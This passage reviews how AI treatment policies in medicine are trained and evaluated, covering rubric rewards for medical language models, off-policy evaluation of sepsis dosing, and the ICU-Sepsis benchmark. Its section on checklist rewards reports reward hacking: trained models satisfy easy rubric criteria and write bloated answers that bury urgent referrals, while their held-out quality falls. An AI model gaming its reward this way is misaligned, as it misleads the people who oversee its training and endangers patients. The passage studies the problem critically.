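### Using a checklist as a reward

Researchers can turn expert criteria into a reward by having a model write several answers to a question, scoring each one, and making the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with HealthBench, using 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing.

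Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google Research (2026) trained three small Qwen models on the HealthBench Consensus conversations in which a member of the public asks for advice. The reward came from their own checklist, RubricsTree, which has more than 100 yes-or-no checks arranged in a tree. For each question, a language model follows the branches that seem relevant and applies the checks at their ends. Test scores rose by 66.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 55.3% for the 1.7-billion model and 40.3% for the 4-billion model. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.50 would count as 66.7%.

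The gains show that a checklist can guide training, but the agreement behind this one comes from few physicians. One physician and eight health researchers or engineers wrote the checks after reviewing about 4,000 real questions. The six-member panel that tested the grader also included only one physician. The panel's ratings agreed with RubricsTree's at a kappa of 0.79, against 0.43 for an older grader. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of physicians and say they are collecting more ratings.

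RubricsTree divides the total weight equally among the branches at each level, which avoids arguments about how important each check is. But each check's weight then depends only on how the team arranged the tree. If a tree has two branches, one with two checks and the other with ten, each check on the first branch is worth 1/4 and each on the second is worth 1/20. An emergency referral could therefore count five times as much on one branch as on the other.

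### Learning the checklist instead of the medicine

A model can also earn a high score by meeting the easy criteria and missing the one that matters, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, scoring its answers by adding up points from automatically generated criteria, as is usual. They then tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria, those specific to each conversation and the consensus criteria, which they had kept out of training.

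| Version of the model | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum improved the first score and cut the second by more than half. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever," it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the conversation, one of which requires that a referral not be buried in text. Length alone didn't explain the drop in the second score, because shortening the answers by 42% did not restore it. A language model did all the grading, but a grader from another model family ranked the methods the same way.

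The grouped version gives credit for a set of related criteria only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose there are ten equal criteria in two groups of five. One answer misses only the emergency referral. Another meets all five criteria in the referral's group and none in the other group. If the criteria are simply added up, the first answer scores 0.9 and the second 0.5, but with grouping both score 0.5.

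Grouping removes the advantage of the answer that missed the referral, but it doesn't make that answer score lower than the other. A penalty for a dangerous dose has the same weakness, because enough points elsewhere can offset it. A team that considers the referral essential could give no reward to any answer that omits it, much as a block removes a dose whatever its value. Grouping also recovered only part of the loss on the consensus criteria, where the trained model still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1.

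Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to another cause. In the checklists they studied, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. After the model was trained on medical questions, graders who used the checklist preferred it to the original on 85.8% of questions, while graders of the same kind without the checklist preferred the original on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

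The grader's accuracy also matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models check the criteria that the trained model had newly learned to satisfy. With a weak grader, the share that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the strong grader, however, the original model was preferred in the comparison above.

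These results suggest that rewarding completeness has risks, even though most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. A model that learns to mention everything may bury the important advice and add false claims. Training on NOHARM's score might encourage this. Wu and colleagues found that a penalty for length barely changed their rankings, but the models they compared had presumably not been trained to maximise the score. They also keep 70% of cases private. This exposes a model that has memorised the public cases, but not one that has learned to list every plausible action, because that habit works on private cases too.

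### Advice on disputed questions

When only agreed ratings count, a model gets little guidance on the remaining cases. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, started with 482 HealthBench conversations about emergency referrals. Physicians' majority votes put 453 of them in a single category, and the researchers excluded the other 29. This makes the test fairer, but it also removes the conversations in which a confident answer is hardest to justify. Rewarding a model only on the 453 would give it no incentive to sound less certain about the 29.

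NOHARM's small deduction for uncertain options doesn't solve this, since a model can avoid the deduction by never mentioning those options. A doctor asking about one of them may need to hear the case for and against it. The sets of nearly equal treatments that some sepsis programs offer would be more useful than a single recommendation or no mention.

Experts who disagree about a treatment can still agree on how a model should discuss it. HealthBench's consensus criteria include responding appropriately to uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 19.2% of cases when judging this, compared with 30.0% when judging whether an answer sought enough context. For a patient in septic shock, a criterion could require an answer to describe both the fluid-heavy and the vasopressor-heavy strategy, state that large trials found no clear difference in deaths, and say which features of the patient might favour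 one strategy. Intensive-care doctors could accept this criterion whether they prefer fluid or vasopressors.

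## Estimating a policy's effect from past records

A policy that gave every patient the same moderate doses of fluid and vasopressor would never break any of the four York rules. It would always treat low blood pressure and never give a maximum dose. But it would also give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure was already high. A low violation rate therefore doesn't show that a policy helps patients, and researchers have to estimate its effect on survival separately.

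### Testing a policy on its own rules

Violation counts are even weaker evidence when the same rules guide both training and testing. Festor and colleagues penalised four unsafe scenarios, then counted how often the retrained AI Clinician still chose them in the training records. Jia and colleagues counted sudden dose changes in patients the program had not seen, but they had also altered the program to avoid those changes. A lower count shows that the policy follows the rules more closely, but not whether it avoids dangers the rules leave out.

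A team could check this by leaving some harms out of training. For example, it could train on scenarios A, B and C, then count violations of D. If the policy had learned to correct low blood pressure by giving too much fluid, violations of D would rise. Festor and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, Tumay and colleagues, and Zhang and Mi all tested their policies on rules they had used in training. Festor and colleagues' count for the original AI Clinician comes closest to a held-out test, because that policy had learned from survival alone. It broke the rules almost as often as doctors did.

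*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows why this matters, since its language model got worse on the criteria held out of training.

### Reweighting past patients

Off-policy evaluation has to judge a new policy from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. Importance sampling does this by counting some patients more heavily than others. If a patient received doses that the new policy favours but doctors seldom choose, that patient has to stand in for many. Yu and Huang set out the standard formulas. In the simplest version, patient *k* has the weight

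wₖ = Π [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π is the new policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and the product runs over every step of the patient's stay. If Rₖ is the patient's total reward and there are *n* patients, the two usual estimates are

Ordinary: V = (1/n) Σ wₖ Rₖ

Weighted: V = Σ wₖ Rₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the new policy always makes the same choice in a given state, and a patient with a two-step stay received the policy's choice at both steps. If doctors make those choices 50% and 20% of the time, the weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.2 = 10. If the doctor had chosen differently at either step, the weight would be zero.

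The ordinary estimate is right on average if the team knows the behaviour policy, but it can vary widely between samples. In an invented set of 100 patients, only four received the policy's choices throughout. Their weights are 60, 40, 30 and 10. The first three lived, scoring +100 each, and the last died, scoring −100. The ordinary estimate is 12,000 / 100 = 120, which is higher than the 100 that would result if everyone had survived. The weighted estimate is 12,000 / 140 ≈ 86. It always stays within the range of the actual rewards, but it has some bias in small samples. Both estimates still depend on only four patients. If the patient with a weight of 60 had died, both would be zero.

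Nobody knows the true probabilities behind doctors' decisions, so researchers estimate them from the records too. If doctors choose a dose 50% of the time but the estimate is 40%, the weight is 25% too large at that step. These errors multiply, so after 15 such steps the combined weight is about 28 times its correct value.

### How quickly the patients run out

Jia and colleagues had 2,160 test patients. Suppose each stayed for 15 four-hour steps, or two and a half days, and the doctors' choice matched the new policy's 60% of the time, independently at each step. We would then expect the doctors' choices to match the policy's at every step for only about one patient (2,160 × 0.6¹⁵).

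| Agreement at each step | Patients who match at all 15 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 445 |
| 80% | 76 |
| 70% | 10 |
| 60% | 1 |

The more a policy departs from ordinary care, the fewer patients in the records were treated as it recommends, so there is less evidence for estimating its effect.

The patients who remain aren't typical either. Over five steps, 60% agreement would leave about 168 patients instead of one, so short stays dominate the estimate. Agreement is probably also more common among patients who need little treatment, because there are fewer ways to disagree about their care.

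### Why withholding treatment can score well

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, point out that this selection can favour an obviously bad policy, such as one that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors nearly always treat them, so the patients' records get weights close to zero and most of the deaths drop out of the estimate. Lists of eligible actions are meant to prevent this.

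In a hypothetical hospital, doctors leave 800 mildly ill patients untreated, and 95% survive. They treat all 200 critically ill patients, and 40% survive. A policy of treating nobody matches the doctors' decisions only in the 800 mild cases.

| | Value on a scale of −100 to +100 |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual results (84% survive) | 68 |
| Treating nobody, ordinary estimate | 72 |
| Treating nobody, weighted estimate | 90 |

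Both methods rank a policy of treating nobody above the doctors' policy. The weighted estimate excludes the critically ill. The ordinary estimate in effect gives each of them a score of zero, halfway between the scores for survival and death, although they averaged −20 even with treatment.

A few exceptions in the records wouldn't necessarily help. If doctors had left two of the 200 patients untreated, each would have a weight of 100, and their outcomes would largely determine the estimate. Those two may also have been the least ill of the group, as many of the untreated patients in scenario A seem to have been.

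Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore put their off-policy estimates in a supplement and make no claim that their policy would achieve better outcomes than clinicians.

### Predicting results with a fitted model

Model-based evaluation uses every patient's record. Researchers fit a model of how patients respond to each dose, then calculate what would happen if the new policy chose the doses. But where doctors rarely gave a dose, the model's estimate of its effect is a guess.

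Such a model can also make doctors' habits look like treatment effects. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* evaluates policies for adjusting a herbal treatment for a bowel disease. The model estimated a value of 0.063 for clinicians' decisions, 0.552 for the learned policy and 0.864 for a policy of always intensifying treatment. The researchers object that always intensifying ignores the burden of treatment, and they acknowledge that doctors intensified treatment more often in sicker patients. They still interpret the gap between the learned policy and the clinicians as room for improvement, although it comes from the same model that rated always intensifying highest.

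Doubly robust estimates combine a model with weights. For a single decision, the estimate is

V = V̂(s) + [ π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ] × [ r − R̂(s, a) ]

V̂ is the model's prediction for the new policy, and R̂ is its prediction for the dose the patient actually received. The last bracket is the model's error, which is multiplied by the weight. Suppose the model predicts a value of 60 for the policy's dose, and doctors gave that dose to two of four similar patients. One scored +100 and the other −100. These two patients each have a weight of 2, so their corrections are +80 and −320. The other two patients' corrections are 0, so the average over all four is −60. This lowers the estimate from 60 to 0, the average score of the two patients who received the dose.

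The method gives the right answer on average if either the model or the weights are correct. If both are wrong, the correction may not help. In a long stay the weights still multiply from step to step, so if the model is poor, the estimate again depends on a few patients.

Researchers can sometimes check these methods against a policy's actual performance. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with a simple sepsis simulator. Weighted importance sampling and model-based evaluation both gave a learned policy a good score, but the policy performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

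The records may also contain little information about what doses do. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on hourly data from 33,779 intensive-care patients to predict changes in three measures of illness over the next 6 to 18 hours. Giving the models the doses that doctors went on to use barely improved the predictions, and replacing those doses with zeros or shuffling them among patients made little difference. Across these tests, the average size of the error differed by no more than 0.1 standard deviations for the organ-failure score and 0.05 for the other two measures.

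Other models could not predict doctors' doses well from the patients' condition, so the doses did vary. Park and colleagues suggest that a range of doses may have similar effects, though their models may have failed to learn to use the information. Similar effects would fit the large fluid trials, which found no clear difference in deaths, and would make any estimate of a large gain from better dosing look doubtful.

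### Reasons the records leave out

All these methods assume no hidden confounding, meaning that the recorded state captures everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a likely violation. Their policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. They attribute the difference partly to families' decisions to stop treatment, which were missing from the data.

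The table gives an invented example of how much this can matter. The records contain only its first row. The other rows divide the same patients by how ill they looked to the doctor, which nobody recorded.

| | Survived with a vasopressor | Survived without |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Looked very ill | 41 of 80 (51%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Looked fairly well | 19 of 20 (95%) | 78 of 90 (87%) |

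If nothing is hidden, 80% of patients survive when nobody is treated and 60% survive when everybody is. If the lower rows are true, about 57% survive when nobody is treated and about 75% survive when everybody is. Both accounts fit the records exactly, so more records of the same kind could not show which is right.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call each such account a compatible world. Their method trains several models that all fit the records but make different assumptions about the hidden factors. It then measures how far the models disagree about the value of each action, and lowers the training target accordingly:

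Q′_target = Q_target − λ × (variance of Q across worlds)

In the example, withholding the drug is worth 80 in one world and 57 in the other, averaging 68.5 with a variance of about 132. Treatment is worth 60 and 75, averaging 67.5 with a variance of about 56. Withholding is slightly better on average. But subtracting λ times the variance, with λ = 0.1, lowers withholding to 55.3 and treatment to 61.9, so the program selects treatment.

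Pace and colleagues tested the method on more than 33,000 intensive-care stays from a Swiss hospital. They hid up to 14 facts about each patient, such as age and diagnoses, and used the hidden facts only in a doubly robust evaluation. With all 14 hidden, their policy scored 62.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 59.6 for imitating doctors and 59.3 for conservative Q-learning. With none hidden, it had no advantage over conservative Q-learning.

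The gain is modest, and the evaluation could correct only for facts that the researchers had removed themselves. Facts the hospital never recorded could still distort the results. The researchers also used off-policy evaluation to choose the strength of the penalty, so the method depends on the kind of estimate that confounding undermines.

Because of such doubts, the researchers also asked six clinicians, from junior doctors to heads of department, to judge 45 artificial patient histories. For each history, a clinician ranked two treatments by expected outcome without knowing which program had proposed each one. One treatment always came from a program that imitated doctors. The clinicians tended to prefer the Delphic policy's choice when much about the patient was hidden, and the imitator's choice when they could see more. This test is useful because the clinicians' opinions don't depend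 on the estimator. But the histories were synthetic, the researchers picked ones on which the programs disagreed, and the clinicians were still only predicting outcomes.

The penalty can also steer a policy away from treatment that experts agree is harmful to withhold. In a simulator where a hidden diagnosis of diabetes affected the response to vasopressors, the worlds differed most on actions that included those drugs, so penalizing disagreement discourages giving them. A program would still need a rule against doing nothing for a patient with a MAP of 45.

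### The values reported for the sepsis policies

Both York sepsis studies used off-policy evaluation to find out what their safety changes cost.

| Study | Clinicians | Original policy | Constrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |
| Festor and colleagues | 0 | 99.5 | 90 |

Festor and colleagues scored their constrained and unconstrained policies with different rewards, so their figures can't support their conclusion that the usual trade-off between safety and performance is "not really apparent here". The unconstrained policy's value of 99.5 counts survival alone, while the constrained policy's 90 also includes a deduction of 30 points for each violation. They call the constrained policy's value only slightly lower and acknowledge that the deduction by itself would lower it.

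The 9.5-point drop could reflect deductions for broken rules, lower survival, or both. If the constrained policy still broke a rule about 0.32 times per patient, the deductions alone would explain the drop, with no loss of survival. If it never broke a rule, the drop would equal 4.75 percentage points of survival, or nearly one extra death in every 20 patients. The policy broke a rule at 1.9% of decision points, or about 0.29 times over a 15-step stay. That would deduct about 8.7 points, which suggests that deductions explain much of the drop. Scoring both policies on survival alone would have separated the two effects.

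Even then, the values would be hard to believe. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, a value of 0 for clinicians implies that about half of their patients died. In Yu and Huang's sample from the same database, 14.5% died, which would give a value of about 71 before discounting. The original AI Clinician's value of 99.5 implies that almost no patients would die under its policy.

Festor and colleagues report how much the estimates varied when they resampled the patients 2,000 times. For the original policy, the middle half of the estimates ran from 99.5 to 99.5. Resampling shows only how much an estimate depends on which of the recorded patients it includes, so this narrow range doesn't establish that the estimate is accurate. If nearly all the patients with the most weight survived, every resample will give the same high value, and none will reveal hidden confounding.

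The figures in the earlier study have different problems. Jia and colleagues put their penalty in the training loss and left the reward alone, so the original policy's 10.9 and the constrained policy's 8.07 are at least on the same scale. Taken at face value, the original policy was 3.74 points ahead of the clinicians and the constrained one only 0.91, so the safety changes removed about three-quarters of the apparent benefit.

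That interpretation is also uncertain. Both policy values come from a model fitted to the records, while the clinicians' value is the average reward their patients received, so errors in the model affect only the policy values. The original policy gave vasopressors much more often than the constrained policy or the clinicians did. It therefore relied more on the model's predictions for treatment that was uncommon in the records, so some of the 2.83 points lost under the constraint may have been overestimation. Jia and colleagues give no margin of error, so even the remaining lead of 0.91 could be due to chance.

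### Mortality and distance from the recommended dose

Some studies offer simpler evidence by plotting the death rate against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the program recommends. If the rate is lowest where the difference is zero, patients seem to do best when doctors happen to agree with the program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) includes such a plot, and Jia and colleagues use plots like this to support both of their policies.

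*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) shows the flaw by drawing the same plot for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. Under the no-treatment policy, the distance from the recommendation is the dose the patient received. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so suppose 10% of patients on no vasopressor die, 25% of those on a low dose and 45% of those on a high dose. The death rate is then lowest at a distance of zero, and the plot appears to show that nobody should receive the drug.

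Random recommendations have a similar problem. With five dose levels, a doctor's dose can be four levels above the recommendation only if the patient received the highest dose, and those patients are the sickest. The plot would show high mortality at that distance whatever the program had learned.

The same comparison still appears in other forms. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, studied the dosing of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients with sepsis after surgery. They classed patients as following the program if their doctors' doses matched its recommendations for most of the stay, and reported that the best program reduced mortality from 1.83% to 0.74%. But no doctor had followed any program, and the patients whose care matched may have died less often because they were less ill.

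### Screening candidate policies

Using several estimators is sensible because they tend to fail in different ways. If a policy scores well under importance sampling but not under a fitted model, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Agreement between estimators is weaker evidence that they are right. In Oberst and Sontag's simulator, two quite different methods overrated the same policy, and hidden confounding can bias all the estimators in the same direction.

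A team can also test the estimator by giving it policies that no doctor would accept, such as treating nobody, giving everyone the maximum dose or choosing at random. If any such policy scores as well as the doctors, the team can't trust the estimator to judge a more plausible one. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues had this problem when a policy of almost no treatment scored about as well as the doctors.

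In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) combined automatic screening with inspection by clinicians. They studied ventilator settings for patients with COVID-19, using data from 1,118 admissions to Dutch intensive-care units. The program chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Experts don't agree on the best values for either.

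They trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each. One always chose the action with the highest value. The other could move each setting by only one step at a time, like a king on a chessboard, to prevent abrupt changes. The screening then had several stages:

1. Off-policy evaluation of all 138,240 policies left 17,182 with good scores.
2. Each survivor had learned from a reward that gave a certain weight to short-term measurements relative to final outcomes. The researchers scored it again under five other weightings, and 9,635 policies (56%) still did well.
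3. They selected the 100 best models and examined how these valued each action and what they recommended for individual patients.

The inspection showed that one model in the top tenth had a marked bias, not apparent from the scores, against a particular combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure. Its recommendations otherwise looked reasonable, but Roggeveen and colleagues thought the bias might rule the model out for clinical use.

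The best score among this many policies is likely to be partly luck. If every policy were exactly as good as the doctors, and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 138,240 would appear about 22 points better than the doctors. The policies are scored on the same data, so their errors are correlated and the effect would be smaller. Scoring the remaining policies under other reward weightings removes those that depend on one choice of reward, but it can't remove an error that all the scores share, because it uses the same patients and estimator. A final check on patients from another hospital would be more independent.

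Inspecting a policy takes clinicians a lot of time, and they may reject it because it is unfamiliar. They can inspect it more consistently if they start with the states where it departs most from ordinary care and label each departure as harmful, disputed or merely unusual.

### Asking experts about the dose nobody gave

Clinicians can also supply some of the missing evidence. For a patient who received a vasopressor, a team can ask clinicians what would probably have happened without it. The evaluation can use their answer, called an annotated counterfactual, at steps where the doctor and the policy differ, so those patients no longer drop out.

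In the invented hospital, clinicians might judge that only 10% of the 200 critically ill patients would have survived without treatment. The estimated survival rate for treating nobody then becomes 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. This is below the doctors' 84%, so treating nobody no longer misleadingly appears better.

This works because the clinicians agree about what happens to untreated patients in shock. Their annotations would help much less in choosing between more fluid and more vasopressor, because clinicians disagree about that choice. There, a team could record a range of answers and check whether the policy still looks better at both ends of the range. Annotations also carry over any mistake that experts share. In 1980, for example, cardiologists would have wrongly annotated beta-blockers as fatal for patients with heart failure.

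### Trials in patients

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, lists prospective validation among the conditions for using reinforcement learning to set doses. A hospital can begin by running the policy on current patients without showing doctors its recommendations. This shows whether the measurements arrive in time and how often the policy would break a rule on new patients. It can't show what the recommended doses would have done, so a randomised trial has to follow.

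The size of that trial depends on how much one trusts the estimates. If we ignore discounting and intermediate rewards, Jia and colleagues' values would imply that about 26% of patients die under clinicians and 14% under the original policy. A trial with about 340 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If the policy actually reduced mortality from 15% to 13%, the trial would need about 9,400 patients for the same chance, six times as many as CLOVERS enrolled.

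An ethics committee would not approve a trial that assigned patients to a treatment experts agree is harmful. It could approve a trial comparing the policy with usual care if both groups followed the same safety rules, much as the CLOVERS trial let doctors give rescue treatment in either group. The trial would then test the policy's choices among the doses experts disagree about, where past records provide the weakest evidence of whether the policy is better.

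## Benchmarks that must guess the effect of rarely given treatments

Before a trial, researchers can test a policy on simulated patients. A simulator built from hospital records can run any policy, however reckless, and count how many simulated patients survive, without reweighting past patients. Other teams can repeat the test exactly. But the simulator must produce an outcome for every dose a policy might choose, and the records contain outcomes only for the doses doctors gave. Many of the actions experts forbid are rare because doctors already avoid them. If doctors almost never give the maximum vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure, the records can't show how much harm it does, so the simulator's builders have to guess.

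### ICU-Sepsis and its two filling rules

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III into a simulator of this kind. Research teams had been building their own versions of the AI Clinician's decision problem, and small differences between them made results hard to compare. Each team also had to apply for access to the patient data. ICU-Sepsis is a set of tables that anyone can download. It keeps the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations. Survival scores 1, death scores 0 and there is no discounting, so a policy's value is the proportion of simulated patients who survive.

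The tables cover 713 states in which a patient is still under treatment and 25 possible doses, for a total of 17,825 state-dose pairs. Choudhary and colleagues estimated what happens next only where doctors had given the dose more than 20 times in that state. This condition was met by 2,238 pairs, or about three doses per state. The other 15,587 pairs, or 87%, are unsupported.

Choudhary and colleagues had a good reason to set the threshold as high as 20. When they tried the AI Clinician's threshold of five, 96% of simulated patients survived under the best policy, although only 77% of the real patients had. They suspect that the policy exploited rare doses that good outcomes had followed by chance. Suppose patients in some state go straight to discharge or death, and 77% survive whatever the dose. The chance that every recorded patient survived is then 21% for a dose with six records and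 0.4% for a dose with 21. With the threshold at 20, 88% of simulated patients survive under the best policy.

The package offers two ways to fill in the unsupported pairs:

- **Mean rule (the default):** the dose has the average effect of the supported doses in that state.
- **Terminate rule:** the dose kills the patient.

If the three supported doses in a state lead to survival rates of 80%, 76% and 72%, every other dose leads to 76% under the mean rule and 0% under the terminate rule. Choudhary and colleagues object to the terminate rule because the deaths are artificial, and because a program's scores would mostly reflect how quickly it learned to avoid them. They see the mean rule as a way to treat unsupported doses as unavailable, not as a prediction of their effects. A program that picks one gets a supported dose at random.

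Learned policies still pick unsupported doses, and the rule a benchmark applies to those doses then largely determines how good the policies look. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, calculated that choosing doses at random saves 78.0% of patients under the mean rule and 0.8% under the terminate rule. The clinicians' policy saves 78.2% and 41.6%, respectively. The policy that Zhang and Mi trained to respect four guideline rules saved 78.4% of patients in ICU-Sepsis, which is about the same as random choice if they used the default mean rule.

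The terminate rule is clearly too harsh when applied to the clinicians' decisions, since 77% of the real patients survived. But the mean rule may still be wrong for other policies. A doctor who gave an unusual dose probably had a reason that isn't recorded in the state, and a program would give the same dose to patients to whom that reason doesn't apply.

### From two guesses to an interval

Alif and colleagues assume the supported pairs are correct and treat the two rules as the ends of a range that contains the policy's true value, without trying to decide which rule is right.

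The lower end needs no assumption. Nothing is worse than death in this scoring, so a policy can't do worse than it does under the terminate rule. The highest conceivable value comes from the opposite guess, that every patient who gets an unsupported dose survives:

V_best = V_term + p

V_term is the value under the terminate rule, and *p* is the share of patients who receive at least one unsupported dose. This upper end is safe but often useless. For the random policy, for example, it is 99.7%.

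A lower upper end requires an assumption that Alif and colleagues call "no hidden benefit". It holds if giving an unsupported dose once, and then following the policy as usual, is no better than giving one of the supported doses in that state at random. A rare dose that works like the usual ones but adds some risk of death would satisfy it. The value under the mean rule is then the upper end:

V_term ≤ true value ≤ V_mean

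The tables can't show whether the assumption is true, because the evidence it concerns is exactly what they lack.

Policy A is certified to beat policy B if A's lower end is above B's upper end. Only B's unsupported doses need the assumption, since A's count as fatal already. To find out how much a claim depends on it, Alif and colleagues raise B's upper end step by step:

V_term(A) > V_mean(B) + κ [V_best(B) − V_mean(B)]

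The test relies fully on the assumption at κ = 0 and not at all at κ = 1. A claim's breakdown value is the largest κ at which the claim still holds.

### Comparing two versions of one policy

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) excludes doses that clinicians had a low estimated probability of giving. Alif and colleagues tested it with and without a mask that also removes every unsupported dose.

| Policy | Patients given an unsupported dose | V_term | V_mean | V_best |
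|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using supported doses only | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| BCQ with the mask | 0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ without the mask | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random choice | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Of 1,000 patients under the unmasked version, 133 receive an unsupported dose at some point, and 705 of the other 867 survive. The terminate rule counts all 133 as dead, which gives a survival rate of 70.5%. The mean rule counts about 97 of them as survivors, which gives 80.2%. If all 133 survived, the rate would be 83.8%.

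The masked version has a single value, 80.3%, because it never uses a filled-in pair. It beats the unmasked version's 80.2% if there is no hidden benefit. Without that assumption, the claim fails because the unmasked version could reach 83.8%. In unrounded values, the unmasked version must gain 0.19 of a possible 3.67 percentage points to catch up, which puts the breakdown value at about 0.05. Two more survivors among the 133 patients would erase the masked version's lead.

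The best supported policy, at 87.5%, beats the unmasked version even without the assumption. Without it, however, the policy isn't certified to beat the clinicians or random choice, because the tables don't rule out that some rarely given doses work very well. The mean rule alone would hide this, since it ranks the unmasked version third among 19 policies even though the intervals don't certify that version to beat any of the others.

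### How often the certified claims are right

ICU-Sepsis has no known ground truth, so Alif and colleagues applied the same construction to artificial problems whose workings they knew completely. One was Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, where two standard estimators had overrated a policy. With exact values for the supported pairs, the method certified 152,237 comparisons, none of which was wrong.

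Only 41,907 of the claims tested the assumption, because the other 110,330 did not need it and could not have been wrong. In most runs, the simulated doctor nearly always chose the best treatment, so treatments that were rare in the records were usually bad ones and the assumption was likely to hold. But there were also no errors in a run where the doctor rarely gave vasopressors that could have helped.

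In a second set of artificial problems, Alif and colleagues could deliberately make the rare actions beneficial. Of the 3,459 claims that relied on the assumption in these problems, 2,342 were wrong. The breakdown value was a useful warning sign, since only 3.0% of the claims with a value above 0.5 were wrong.

A real benchmark must also estimate the supported pairs from records. When Alif and colleagues did this, 10.6% of certified claims were wrong in the sepsis simulator and 9.2% in the other problems. Most of the errors in the sepsis simulator came from comparisons in which neither policy ever used an unsupported treatment, so the filling rule did not cause them. The method also lost its advantage over simpler ones. Selecting the same number of claims by largest gap under the terminate rule gave an error rate of 9.0%.

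Merging different patients into one state can cause more errors. When the states left out whether a patient had diabetes, 43.7% of certified claims were wrong. ICU-Sepsis also groups patients into broad states, and nobody knows which differences between patients are lost in the grouping. The intervals can be widened to allow for estimation error, but those with a statistical guarantee were too wide to certify any claims.

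On ICU-Sepsis itself, Alif and colleagues compared 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. The method certified 72.9% of all pairs, but mostly pairs in which neither policy used an unsupported dose. Where the filling rule could matter, the results were much weaker:

| How much hidden benefit the test allows for | Share of these comparisons certified |
|---|---|
| None (κ = 0) | 46.3% |
| A tenth of the maximum (κ = 0.1) | 24.9% |
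| Any amount (κ = 1) | 6.6% |

The ranking of policies that choose doses outside the supported set therefore depends mostly on the filling rule, or on an assumption about doses that hardly anyone received.

### Why restricting a policy seems to cost nothing

Researchers often want to know how much a safety restriction lowers survival. They can't use ICU-Sepsis to measure this for a restriction to supported doses, because the reduction is zero by construction under either filling rule.

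Under the mean rule, an unsupported dose gives the average result of the supported doses, which can't exceed the best of them. In a state where the supported doses give 80%, 76% and 72%, the other 22 doses all give 76%, so the best policy picks the first dose even without a limit on unsupported doses. Under the terminate rule, the unsupported doses are fatal. The best policy therefore never needs an unsupported dose under either rule, and limiting their use, however strictly, doesn't worsen the best achievable result.

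In reality, limiting a policy to supported treatments can make it much worse. One of Alif and colleagues' simulated doctors almost never gave antibiotics, so most of the best treatments were unsupported. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for discharge, the best policy had a true value of 0.44, and the best policy limited to supported treatments had a true value of −0.07. A benchmark that applied the mean rule to that doctor's records would assign antibiotics the average effect of the treatments without them.

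In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used software that computes exact probabilities to find "hard bounds" on survival in ICU-Sepsis, and trained a shielded policy that reached the best survival available. The analysis assumes that all 25 doses are available in every state, which makes the filled-in pairs easy to overlook. The bounds are exact for the completed tables, but they don't bound the effect of the unsupported doses on real patients. A more useful result is that the policy based its choices mainly on previous doses instead of the patient's changing condition, which couldn't be seen from its survival score.

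### What a panel could add

Experts may know something about a dose that isn't in the records. If a panel agrees that a dose is harmful in a certain state, that is a reason to believe it has no hidden benefit there. A team could then use the mean rule as the upper end only for doses that experts agree are harmful, and allow for full survival after any unsupported dose that experts dispute or have not rated. This is an inference from the mathematics. Alif and colleagues did not use expert judgements, and nobody seems to have tested the idea.

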